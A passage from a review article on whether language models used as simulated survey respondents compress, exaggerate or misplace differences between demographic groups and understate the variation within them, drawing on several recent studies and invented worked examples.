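This contrast explains which differences the models compressed, but it makes the conflict between the studies harder to explain. Wang and colleagues found the most compression on questions about attitudes or beliefs. Almost all the questions in *When Synthetic Users Fail* were of this kind, yet the models in that study exaggerated the differences between groups.

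A more promising explanation is the form of the answer. If a model gives each persona its group's most likely answer, it can turn a difference of 20 points into one of 100. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments with simulated respondents, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Wang and colleagues discuss a Pew evaluation that drew one answer per respondent, and they warn that this method can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

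Chen and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also asked their models for a probability for every option. The table gives the median excess in the share of variance explained, in percentage points. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which often failed to return usable probabilities.

| Model | American, single answers | American, probabilities | World, single answers | World, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
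| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 |

Asking for probabilities reduced the excess for the Llama model but made little difference for Sonnet. About 40% of Haiku's probability answers to the world questions were unusable, so its apparent improvement there is less reliable. Asking for single answers probably contributed to the exaggeration in some models, but it does not explain all of it.

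*Necessary for What?* calculated how likely the open models were to write each answer instead of asking them to state percentages, which may have contributed to compression. If a model gives the same option a probability near 100% for every group, its estimates for those groups can hardly differ. When the prompt contained only earlier answers, the models' estimates for the whole population were 22 to 51 points away from the survey, so their probabilities were often badly wrong. The link to compression is conjecture, because the study did not compare these probabilities with stated percentages from the same model. Claude Haiku 5.5, which did state percentages, also had a low ratio of .21.

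### How the measures favour different conclusions

The two studies also selected different comparisons. Wang and colleagues left out those where the real difference was smaller than 5 points, while Chen and colleagues included them. The invented example below shows why this matters. A model estimates a difference of 10 points between librarians and surveyors on each of four statements, whatever the real difference is.

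| Statement | Real difference | Model's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 10 points | 5 |
| 2 | 4 points | 10 points | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 points | 10 points | .5 |
| 4 | 25 points | 10 points | .4 |

The median ratio across all four statements is 1.5, which suggests that the model exaggerates differences between groups. If a researcher leaves out the first two statements, the median falls to .45, which suggests that the model compresses those differences. Both descriptions of the same model are correct for the statements they cover.

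In 28% of the comparisons on the world questions, Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by no more than 10. Wang and colleagues would have left out many such cases. Their rule is sensible for testing whether a model reproduces known differences, but it cannot detect differences that exist only in the model's answers. It also tends to select comparisons where chance inflated the survey's difference, so even a perfect model would tend to have a ratio slightly below 1.

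Small samples bias the other study's results in the opposite direction. With about 100 simulated people and seven political categories, each category has about 14 people on average. If 18% of every category had great confidence in banks, random variation alone would produce a gap of nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest categories. The full survey has far more people, so its gap contains much less noise. The models' answers vary less than people's, which reduces this noise, but the published ratios probably still overstate how much the models exaggerate the differences between groups.

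Noise cannot explain the result for banks. With seven categories and 100 people, political views would explain only about 6% of the variation by chance, but Chen and colleagues found 67%. That percentage still does not measure the gap between groups, because the share of variance explained also rises when a model makes the members of each group answer too much alike. Dividing 67% by 1.5% therefore does not show that the models exaggerated the political gap in confidence about 45 times.

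The two studies differ in selection and sample size, but nobody has measured how much of the conflict between their results these differences explain. Researchers could measure this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with and without political labels, collecting both single answers and stated percentages, and applying both studies' measures to equal samples of people and personas.

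## Which groups differ, and on what

A model can get the overall size of group differences right but assign them to the wrong groups or attributes. In the error identity, this is error of order. Comparing many groups on one attribute tests whether the model assigns differences to the right groups, and comparing two groups on many attributes tests whether it assigns them to the right attributes.

We can test whether a model correctly identifies which groups differ by comparing many groups on one attribute, and what two groups differ on by comparing them on many attributes.

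### The scores in Population Fidelity

The most detailed comparison of many groups is *Population Fidelity*, by da Silva and colleagues. It reuses the data and prompts of *Machine Bias* (2025), by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues. The data come from the World Values Survey in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States between 1995 and 2018. The four questions are about happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services, and whether most people can be trusted.

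Boelaert and colleagues sorted 26,981 respondents by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They merged rare combinations until every group had at least 20 people, which left 687 groups, or 639 for the political question. Each prompt imitates an interview in which a person has already given these details, and the model supplies the next answer.

All the scores use a distance between two sets of answers. If 40% of one group and 30% of another think most people can be trusted, the distance is .10. On questions with more than two options, the distance also depends on how far along the scale answers would have to move for the two sets to match. It is 0 when two groups answer identically and 1 when everyone in one group chooses one end of the scale and everyone in the other chooses the opposite end.

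- **Accuracy** = 1 − average distance between the model's answers for a group and the group's real answers
- **Adaptability ratio** = median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers ÷ the same median in the survey
- **Structure** = rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's distances, over all pairs of groups
- **Centre alignment** = 1 − distance between the average of all groups in the model's answers and in the survey

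The adaptability score is the ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller, so halving and doubling the differences both score .5. A negative structure correlation counts as zero. The overall Population Fidelity Score is the cube root of accuracy × adaptability × structure, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. Centre alignment is reported separately.

These scores match the psychologists' components only roughly. Centre alignment is closest to level error, but it doesn't show whether the model's estimate is too high or too low, and it also falls when the model gets the average right but the spread of answers wrong. Accuracy combines all the errors, as mean squared error does. The adaptability ratio measures exaggeration and compression. Structure is closest to correlational accuracy, but it has an important limitation, because the distance between two groups doesn't show in which direction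 they differ.

Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the gap with three groups, A, B and C, which average 4, 5 and 6 on an attitude scale from 0 to 10. The first three models in the table are theirs. The fourth, added here, swaps A and C and so reverses every difference.

| Model | Centre alignment | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives every group the same answers | 1 | .93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
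| 2. Exaggerates the differences | 1 | .93 | .60 | 1 | .82 |
| 3. Swaps B and C | 1 | .93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Swaps A and C | 1 | .87 | 1 | 1 | .95 |

Model 4 gets the best overall score because A and C are still the two groups furthest apart. A model can therefore get a high structure score without having the differences the right way round. A low score is still evidence against a model, because a model with every difference right would score 1 if the survey had no sampling error.

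Structure scores also run much lower than ordinary correlations. If the groups' averages follow a bell curve along one scale, a weak correlation r between the model's averages and the real ones gives a structure score of about .6 × r². A structure score of .06 corresponds to a correlation of about .3, positive or negative, and a score of .5 to a correlation of about .8. This conversion is approximate and not part of the framework, but without it readers could compare structure scores with the human correlations and conclude that the models' averages are almost unrelated to the real ones.

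### Good averages and misplaced differences

da Silva and colleagues tested six open models, each as released and in two versions with further training on German or Mexican survey data. They added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and, as a link to the earlier study, two sets of answers from the older Mixtral model. Combining the versions, the questions and the two ways of collecting answers gave 164 tests.

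Median accuracy was .83 and median structure was .06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 tests, and adaptability was the lowest in the other five.

An accuracy of .83 is less impressive when compared with a baseline that predicts the average of all the groups in the survey for each one. This baseline matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 tests. The table shows the results for written replies.

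| Question | Baseline accuracy | Median accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | .90 | .86 |
| Political position | .91 | .88 |
| Religious attendance | .85 | .71 |
| Trust | .87 | .68 |

The baseline has an advantage because it uses the survey's own average, which the models had to estimate. A model that got every difference between groups right but overestimated every group's trust by 20 points would score below the baseline. A model that scores below the baseline may therefore still have learned something about the groups, but an accuracy of .83 is not evidence that it has.

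The low structure scores are better evidence of misplaced differences, although survey noise lowers them, as it does other correlations. With about 39 respondents per group, two groups that were both evenly split on trust would still differ by about 9 points on average in the survey.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because some models did much better on the same data. GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score of .73 on religious attendance, compared with only .27 to .42 on the other three questions. No model's accuracy on religious attendance exceeded .83 with written replies, so Terra's structure score there must have been at least .46, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly .8.

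Newer models may be better in this respect. Da Silva and colleagues also scored the archived answers of a GPT-3 model and compared them with Terra's in 120 cases, each within a category such as one country or one age group. Terra had the better structure score in 109 cases but the better adaptability score in only 25. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than Terra.

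Responding more strongly to a person's traits did not usually make a model better at identifying which groups differ. In 52 tests of models without the extra training, the models compressed the differences between groups in 43 and exaggerated them in nine. Only one of those nine tests had a structure correlation above .1. In the other eight, the exaggerated differences showed little relation to the real ones.

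### One answer for nearly everyone

Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers to opinion polls are strongly biased and vary little on each topic, and that the bias changes unpredictably from one topic to the next. They call this "machine bias" to distinguish it from a consistent preference for the views of particular groups.

On happiness, the median distance between two groups was .115 in the survey but only .033 in Mixtral's answers. When a model gives almost the same answer for everyone, its error for a group depends mainly on how far the group is from that answer. A group's distance from the model's usual answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the errors, and it contributed more than the groups' demographic traits did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question.

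Suppose a model estimates that 50% of people in every occupation would agree with a statement. The estimate will be exactly right for an occupation where the true figure is 50% and wrong by 20 percentage points for one where it is 70%. On another statement, the estimate could be more accurate for the second occupation. A researcher who used only the first statement might conclude that the model represents the first occupation better, even though it gave the same estimate for both.

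Too little variation is only part of the problem, since some models exaggerate the differences between groups. When a model compresses these differences, increasing them would correct the compression but also enlarge any that the model had assigned to the wrong groups.

The exact scores also depend on how researchers run a model. When da Silva and colleagues reran Mixtral with the original prompts, its next-word probabilities gave equivalent results on all four questions, but its written replies did not. The replies' average distance from the survey rose by .05 on religious attendance and fell by .14 on trust. These differences could be due to chance, or to the new run's use of a compressed copy of the model and different software.

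### Training on national surveys

Further training on a country's survey results seems likely to help models that know too little about that country. da Silva and colleagues tried this, following a method called CultureLLM. They trained each model on 50 World Values Survey questions and many paraphrases of them, with a single answer to each derived from the country's overall results. None of the four test questions was in the training data.

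The Mexican training moved the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, raising centre alignment within Mexico by .038, but the overall score there fell by .010. The German training moved the average answers further from the German average, lowering centre alignment within Germany by .084. In both countries the models' answers became less suitable for comparing groups. The median adaptability score fell from .75 to .50 in Germany and from .62 to .42 in Mexico, while structure hardly changed.

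A likely explanation is that the training examples do not describe respondents, so the target answer for Mexico is the same for a student as for a pensioner. The model can learn the national answer perfectly without learning how Mexicans differ from one another. Training it to give one answer per country may also make it less sensitive to a person's age or job.

da Silva and colleagues tried two other kinds of training data on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Data on how a whole country's answers were distributed raised median centre alignment from .84 to .88 without reducing variation between groups as the CultureLLM method had. The overall score rose in three of eight tests, fell in three and stayed at zero in two. Some of the data covered the test questions on happiness and trust, which may have helped.

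The other data set contained 71,026 answer distributions for 22 groups of Americans, so it did describe differences between groups, but the overall score still fell in six of eight tests. It rose only on religious attendance, the question that overlapped most with the training data. Knowledge of how American groups differ on one set of questions apparently did not transfer to other questions about groups in five countries. A larger model might generalise better.

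### Saudi and American personas

Comparing two groups on several attributes can reveal a reversed difference, which distances between groups cannot. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 questions about values as 12 Saudi personas and 12 American personas with matching ages and genders, in English and Arabic and with eight forms of prompt. The answers produce scores on six dimensions devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

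The table gives the Saudi score minus the American score. The criterion column uses Hofstede's published scores, and the next column replaces his Saudi figures with those Almutairi and colleagues published in 2021. The model's figures come from the English questions and the main form of prompt.

| Dimension | Hofstede | Almutairi | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (accepting unequal power) | +55 | +32 | +37 |
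| Individualism | −66 | −43 | −74 |
| Masculinity (valuing competition and success) | −2 | −19 | +10 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +18 | +16 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | +1 | −33 |
| Indulgence (free enjoyment of life) | −16 | −54 | −43 |

Asseri and Asseri treat each column as an arrow in six dimensions. The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared differences. They then calculate three figures:

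- **Share covered** = sum of (model difference × criterion difference) ÷ sum of squared criterion differences
- **Cosine** = sum of (model difference × criterion difference) ÷ (length of the model's arrow × length of the criterion's arrow)
- **Discrepancy** = length of (model's arrow − criterion's arrow) ÷ length of the criterion's arrow

With Hofstede's scores as the criterion, the share covered was 87%, the cosine .82 and the discrepancy 62%. These figures are compatible because the share does not include movement in other directions. Someone who should walk 100 metres north, but walks 87 metres north and 61 metres east, has covered 87% of the distance north and is still 62 metres from the destination.

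JEV's arrow is 100 points long and Hofstede's is 94, so in the terms used for other studies, JEV made almost no error in the overall size of the differences. Its main error is in which dimensions the differences fall on. The cosine resembles a correlation, but it does not change if a researcher relabels individualism as collectivism and reverses the sign of both figures, so it avoids the weakness Budescu found in correlations.

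The largest error is on long-term orientation, where the model gets the sign of the difference wrong. The index counts national pride and doing a service to a friend as short-term, and JEV rated both as more important to its Saudi personas. The real difference may be close to zero, so the sign matters less than the size, and the model's −33 is far from both +10 and +1.

Other errors depend on the criterion. JEV's difference between Saudis and Americans on indulgence is nearly three times Hofstede's but smaller than Almutairi's, so it is an exaggeration by the first criterion and an understatement by the second. Hofstede's scores come from unmatched samples and different periods, and Asseri and Asseri treat them as a reference point, not as an accurate description of Saudis and Americans today. Because there are only six dimensions, the cosine is sensitive to a change in any one of them.

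In Arabic, the share covered fell to 62%, while the discrepancy stayed about the same at 60%. JEV made both the correct and the mistaken differences between the personas smaller. Reporting only the share would have made the Arabic answers look much less accurate than the English ones. The language of the questions mattered far more than the language of the persona description, but there was only one Arabic translation, so its wording may be responsible.

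### Differences that people do not show

Some groups hardly differ on a given attribute, so a model that predicts a large difference between them is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested for this error with eight abstract artworks and four Rorschach inkblots, which have no agreed meaning for a model to reproduce. They showed 300 people four of the images each and asked them to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. For each pair of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of the two groups would write. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks.

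To measure how different the groups' words were, the researchers gave each set of words to GPT-4o mini and asked which of the two groups it probably came from. The table shows how often the model was right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Groups | People's own words | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions | Llama's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 90% | 79% |
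| Men and women | 54% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60% | 77% | 99.9% | 97% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 97% | 86% |

People's own words were nearly impossible to tell apart by group, but people expected moderate differences and the models predicted very large ones. Zhao and colleagues call the human error "stereotype exaggeration" because they think people amplified real but faint tendencies. They call the models' error "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted words had little connection with what either people or the models had written in their own answers.

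The predictions were clearly far from reality, but the difference in kind is less certain. For Republicans and Democrats, the classifier found no real tendency that people could have amplified. The researchers had also falsely told the people making predictions that earlier studies had found significant differences between the groups, which encouraged them to invent differences.

The classifier is another weakness. It had no training on people's actual answers, so it might miss unexpected differences between men and women. It would also recognise stereotypes more easily if they matched its own. With Llama as the classifier, GPT-4o mini's predictions for men and women were identifiable 71% of the time instead of 85%, compared with 64% for people's predictions.

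Zhao and colleagues also mapped the words by meaning, and the models' predictions fell in different areas from people's answers. This supports their account but does not directly compare the differences between groups. A researcher could make that comparison by checking whether the words a model assigns more often to women are words women use more often. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the same test on current models could give different results.

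### Occupations by sex

Models do much better when asked which jobs women and men usually do. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) had 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria rate who most often does 12 occupations and 10 household activities in their country, and put the same questions to eight models. The answers of the five general-purpose models correlated .81 with the survey on average.

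A correlation of .81 would give a structure score of about .5 by the rough conversion above. The models therefore did far better on this task than on the typical test in *Population Fidelity*, though probably no better than Terra did on religious attendance.

The correlation of .81 measures agreement with a human stereotype. In the United States that stereotype is accurate. Ratings from only 30 Americans correlated .95 with labour statistics across the 12 occupations. In India the correlation was .42 overall but .89 for five formal occupations such as doctor and engineer. The disagreement was mostly about informal work, where official surveys undercount women, so a model that disagreed with the Indian statistics might be closer to the truth than one that matched them.

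Occupations are easier for a model to judge than survey attitudes, probably because the real differences are large and widely reported. Some jobs are almost entirely male and others almost entirely female. Governments publish the figures every year, and many people write about them. A model is much less likely to have read, for example, how trusting widowed, retired women in Russia were in 1996.

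A model that orders occupations accurately when asked directly may do so less accurately in the stories it writes. When Kazemi and colleagues asked for scripts and other media about a person in each role, without mentioning gender, the correlation with the survey fell by about .23 on average. The general-purpose models' answers to direct questions implied that men do 44% of the work across the roles, but 66% of the characters they wrote were men. For cooks, men's share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% of the characters. For India and Nigeria, the shift towards men was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba as in English.

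Chen and colleagues found the opposite level error in English stories, which overrepresented women. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in the roles chosen, the countries named, the languages, and whether researchers identify a character's gender from names or pronouns.

Prompts meant to correct the overall share of women can destroy the order of roles by that share. GPT-5.1's characters correlated .45 with the survey when the prompt gave no instruction about gender. The correlation fell to −.22 when the prompt asked for diverse and balanced representation, and to −.09 when it told the model not to default to a male protagonist. Both instructions produced too many women. An instruction to match the real demographics of each role avoided that error but did not reliably raise the correlation in any of the eight models.

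## Variation within groups

A model can estimate exactly how librarians and surveyors differ on average and still describe librarians as if they all thought alike. Judd and Park's measure of this error, dispersion inaccuracy, is the perceived spread minus the actual spread. Understating the spread within groups can also make the differences between groups look larger than they are, so it affects several of the results on exaggeration.

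### How psychologists measure perceived spread

Psychologists mainly use two tasks to measure how much people think a group's members vary. In the range task, which Judd and colleagues gave their Colorado students, participants mark where a group's average falls on a scale, then where its highest and lowest members fall. The perceived range is the distance between the highest and lowest marks. In the other task, participants estimate how a group's members are distributed along a scale, and researchers calculate a standard deviation from the estimates.

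The table below uses invented data to show how satisfied 100 librarians are with their commute, on a scale of 1 to 5, and how two judges think the librarians answered.

| Satisfaction | Actual | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

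Judge C gets the mean right but has a dispersion inaccuracy of about −0.5. Judge D has almost no dispersion inaccuracy but underestimates librarians' mean satisfaction.

The range task is harder to score, because the range a researcher finds depends on how many members of the group they measure. If an attribute follows a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 10 people are about 3 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 5 for 100 people and 6.5 for 1,000. A judge who imagines all the librarians in a country will therefore give a wider range than a researcher finds in a sample of 100, even if the judge knows the standard deviation exactly.

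Perceived dispersion differs from perceived stereotypicality, which is how far a judge thinks a group has its stereotypic attributes and lacks its counterstereotypic ones. A judge may think accountants are very careful on average but vary a lot, or that they are only slightly more careful than other people but nearly all alike. Judd and colleagues describe both perceptions as components of perceived variability and say they can be almost unrelated.

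When an attribute has only two values, the percentage of a group with each value determines the variation, so a judge cannot make a separate error about variation. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement and everyone else disagrees, the standard deviation is the square root of .6 × .4, or .49. If 95% agrees, it is .22. A judge who overestimates the size of a majority therefore also underestimates the variation. To measure variation separately, researchers need a scale with at least three points.

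### Whether people see groups as too uniform

People usually judge groups they do not belong to as less varied than their own, a tendency psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. Guinote and colleagues (2002) describe the effect as consistent but not universal. They also note that people rely more on a stereotype when judging an individual if they think the group varies little.

The out-group homogeneity effect is a difference between two perceptions, so it does not show which one is wrong. Suppose librarians and surveyors both have a standard deviation of 20 points on some attitude, and a librarian estimates 27 for librarians and 20 for surveyors. The librarian shows the effect but is right about surveyors and overestimates how much librarians differ among themselves.

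In *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, Judd, Ryan and Park tested judgements for error by comparing them with group members' self-ratings. They used both discrepancies and sensitivity correlations. For dispersion, these correlations measure whether a judge knows on which attributes a group's members vary most. Judges were less sensitive about the out-group, especially its stereotypicality, and this difference was related to how far they underestimated the out-group's variability relative to their own group's.

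Judges also overestimated how stereotypic the out-group was, but whether they overestimated or underestimated its dispersion depended on how the researchers measured dispersion. The study therefore supports the view that people overgeneralise about out-groups, but not the claim that they always underestimate the variation within them.

People can overestimate the variation within a group. Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, measured the attitudes and behaviour of a student population, then asked people to estimate how 100 students would be distributed on each. The estimates were too spread out overall. If people tend to overestimate variation, a model that underestimates it is not simply reproducing a universal human error.

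### Three kinds of spread in a model

Researchers have measured variation within groups in three ways. They ask a model to estimate the spread of a group's answers, for example by giving the percentage of librarians who choose each answer to a question. They have the model simulate members of the group and measure how much the answers vary. They also have it write many texts about the group and measure how similar the texts are.

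Asking a model to state the distribution of answers is the closest equivalent of the psychologists' task. In a comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, GPT-4 was more accurate when it stated the distribution than when it simulated answers.

That comparison does not isolate spread, however. Judges C and D above would get the same score, because 20% of the answers would have to move in both cases, although only judge C describes librarians as too alike. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understates variation has to compare the standard deviation of each stated distribution with the survey's.

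A model's next-word probabilities give another distribution, which may not match the one it states. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the two for the same group and question, and measures how far they differ on which answer is most likely. When they differ, the model's belief about spread depends on how it is measured, as its beliefs about averages do.

Simulated answers raise a further problem, because repeated samples from one model are not different people. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 70% when told to answer as a librarian. If a researcher runs the same prompt 100 times, about 70 answers will be "agree". The other 30 or so come from random draws, not from librarians with different lives or opinions, and the researcher can change their number with a setting called temperature.

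Sampling at a given temperature raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.3, a 70% chance of "agree" becomes 94%, and at 2 it becomes 60%. The model has the same information about librarians in each case, yet its simulated librarians look nearly unanimous at 0.3 and closely divided at 2.

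### Flattened identity groups

The best-known evidence that models make groups too uniform comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's (2024) *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, such as Asian people, Millennials and people with impaired vision. Some identities combined race and gender.

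Participants wrote free-text answers to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society, or what they thought about immigration. Four models from 2023, instructed to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, answered the same questions. For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from people with that identity and 100 from each model.

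They measured the variety of the answers in four ways:

- the share of words and two-word phrases in an answer that appeared in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers
- the average distance between pairs of answers in an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning
- the total variance of those embeddings
- the number of points used on a five-point scale, such as how challenging an answer made life seem

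Before analysing the answers, they removed explicit identity words such as "woman", so that these labels could not make the texts look alike.

All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When the models described being non-binary, they often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. The human answers varied more, and one participant reported using both "he" and "they".

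Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4 brought the number of unusual words and phrases in its answers up to the human level, but only by making the answers partly incoherent. They still varied less than people's answers by the other three measures, so more randomness in the choice of words evidently did not produce a human range of opinions.

The measures agree, which makes the result convincing, though each has weaknesses. People rated their own answers on the five-point scale, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so part of the difference between their ratings could come from the rater. People also write in different styles, which makes their texts more varied even when their opinions agree.

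A more important limitation is that every answer from a model for a given identity came from the same prompt. The 100 women who took part differed in age, income, religion and much else, but the model was told only to speak as a woman. The study shows that sampling one prompt repeatedly cannot replace 100 women, but it did not test how much variety a model would produce with 100 detailed descriptions of different women.

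In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues compared ways of getting varied answers to questions such as what harms a new app might cause. For three of the four models, invented personas with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal tended to produce more varied answers than demographic labels did. Some of that variety was superficial, because the answers often repeated details from the persona.

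Models differed from people in what they wrote as well as in how much it varied. Wang and colleagues asked some participants to imitate a group they did not belong to, then tested whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to the group's own answers. For questions about what it is like to have impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons across four models and six measures. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 even mentioned not being able to see images of the border. This error is closer to excessive stereotypicality than to a lack of dispersion.

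### Why simulated people vary too little

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to cross-entropy, the score that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text, arguing that it rewards the most likely output. This explanation is incomplete. Cross-entropy penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers use each word. If 60% of writers would continue a sentence with "agree" and 40% with "disagree", a model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.85.

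Later chatbot training is a more plausible cause. Wang and colleagues suggest it explains why the two GPT models were especially flat. But their study cannot test this explanation because all four models had some training of this kind, although one developer had removed moralising answers from the training examples.

A model with accurate beliefs can still understate the variation within a group, for a simpler reason. Suppose the answers within a group have a standard deviation of 20, which is a variance of 400, and the traits in the prompts account for 10% of that variance. If the model gives each persona the average answer of people with the same traits, its answers will have a variance of only 40, or a standard deviation of 6.3. The missing 360 is variation among people who share those traits. A model can reproduce it only by drawing answers at random with the right probabilities.

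Like the cautious IQ estimates of Cronbach's teacher, this lack of spread does not show that the model believes the group is uniform.

More detailed prompts should help, since they account for more of the variance. If the traits and earlier answers in a prompt accounted for half of it, the standard deviation in the example would be 14.1 instead of 6.3. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that, in a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people with earlier survey answers in their prompts gave more diverse answers on all four scales than those with only demographic traits.

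But even very detailed prompts do not always restore the full spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) created a simulated counterpart for each of 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. Each prompt contained a person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before anyone had collected the human answers, so the model could not have memorised them.

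On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was .06 for the simulated answers, 40% lower than the .10 for the 1,161 people who took the 2026 survey. These figures describe the whole sample, so they include differences between groups, but most of the missing variance must be within groups. If two groups of equal size have averages 0.65 standard deviations apart, which is a substantial difference, that difference accounts for only about 11% of the variance in all the answers, so removing it completely would not reduce the variance by 40%.

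GPT-4.1 was also poor at identifying the questions on which people varied most. The rank correlation between its variances and the real ones was .31, compared with .92 between two random halves of the human sample. Further training on answers from an earlier year of the survey raised the correlation to about .44, but the model's answers still varied too little.

The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a persona's most likely answer even more likely, so part of the shortfall probably came from this setting rather than from the model. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a leading model.

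*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simulated samples can match people's average answers but vary too little. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulation methods on two World Values Survey questions, one about competition and one about satisfaction with the political system. Several existing methods concentrated their predictions on a few options, while a new method called PARADE came closer to the real spread of answers. Two questions are only an illustration, but the results suggest that the loss of variation depends partly on the simulation method.

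A high correlation between models and people does not rule out this error. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked people and models to rate tweets with spellings such as "nvr" for "never" on the tweet's formality and the writer's carefulness and age. The two sets of ratings generally correlated strongly but differed noticeably in their distribution and variability.

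### How lost spread can look like exaggeration

Too little variation within groups can make a model appear to exaggerate the differences between them. The share of variance explained depends on both. For two groups of equal size:

**Share of variance explained = (half the difference between the means)² ÷ [(half the difference between the means)² + (SD within each group)²]**

When two groups are the same size, each group's mean differs from the overall mean by half the gap between the groups, and the variance between groups is the square of that half. Suppose equal numbers of librarians and surveyors average 55 and 45 on an attitude scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 within each occupation. The variance between groups is 5², or 25, and the variance within groups is 20², or 400. Occupation therefore explains 25 ÷ 425, or 5.9%, of the variance.

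If a model gets both averages right but its simulated people have a standard deviation of only 5, the variance within groups is 25. Occupation then explains 25 ÷ 50, or 50%, of the total variance. The model seems to treat occupation as more than eight times as important as it is, although it has not exaggerated the difference between the averages.

| Answers | Difference between means | SD within each group | Share of variance explained |
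|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10 | 20 | 5.9% |
| Model with a quarter of the spread | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Model with four times the difference | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Model with half the difference and an eighth of the spread | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |

The last model halves the real difference between groups, so by the usual measure it compresses that difference. However, the share of variance explained by group membership is still far too high.

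The earlier example of accurate predictions has the same effect. If a model gave each persona the average answer of people with the same traits, the standard deviation would fall from 20 to 6.3. Occupation would then explain 38% of the variance instead of 5.9%, even though the model had no false beliefs about either group.

The same calculation applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that political views explained 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among people, but up to 67% in a model. If the groups' averages were accurate, the model's standard deviation within groups would have to be about one-twelfth of the real one to produce this contrast. If the differences between groups were three times too large, it would have to be about a quarter of the real one. The second explanation is more plausible because the models in that study also exaggerated the differences between groups.

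Differences expressed in standard deviations have the same weakness. On a question about local businesses, Bafna and colleagues predicted that city residents would be 0.65 standard deviations less satisfied than county residents. The variance of the simulated answers was only .03, so this is a difference of about .11 on the scale from 0 to 1. People's answers had an average variance of .10 across all the questions, and with that variance the same .11 would be 0.36 standard deviations.

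Researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting the difference between groups in the original units, along with the standard deviation within each group. This does not work for yes-or-no questions, because the percentage who answer yes also determines the spread. If 60% of a group agrees with a statement and a model estimates 95%, the same error makes the average too high and the variation too low.

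### Texts about different groups

Some researchers have studied whether models describe certain groups as more uniform than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each of these eight groups in each of 13 kinds of text, including biographies, funny stories and social media profiles, for a total of 52,000.

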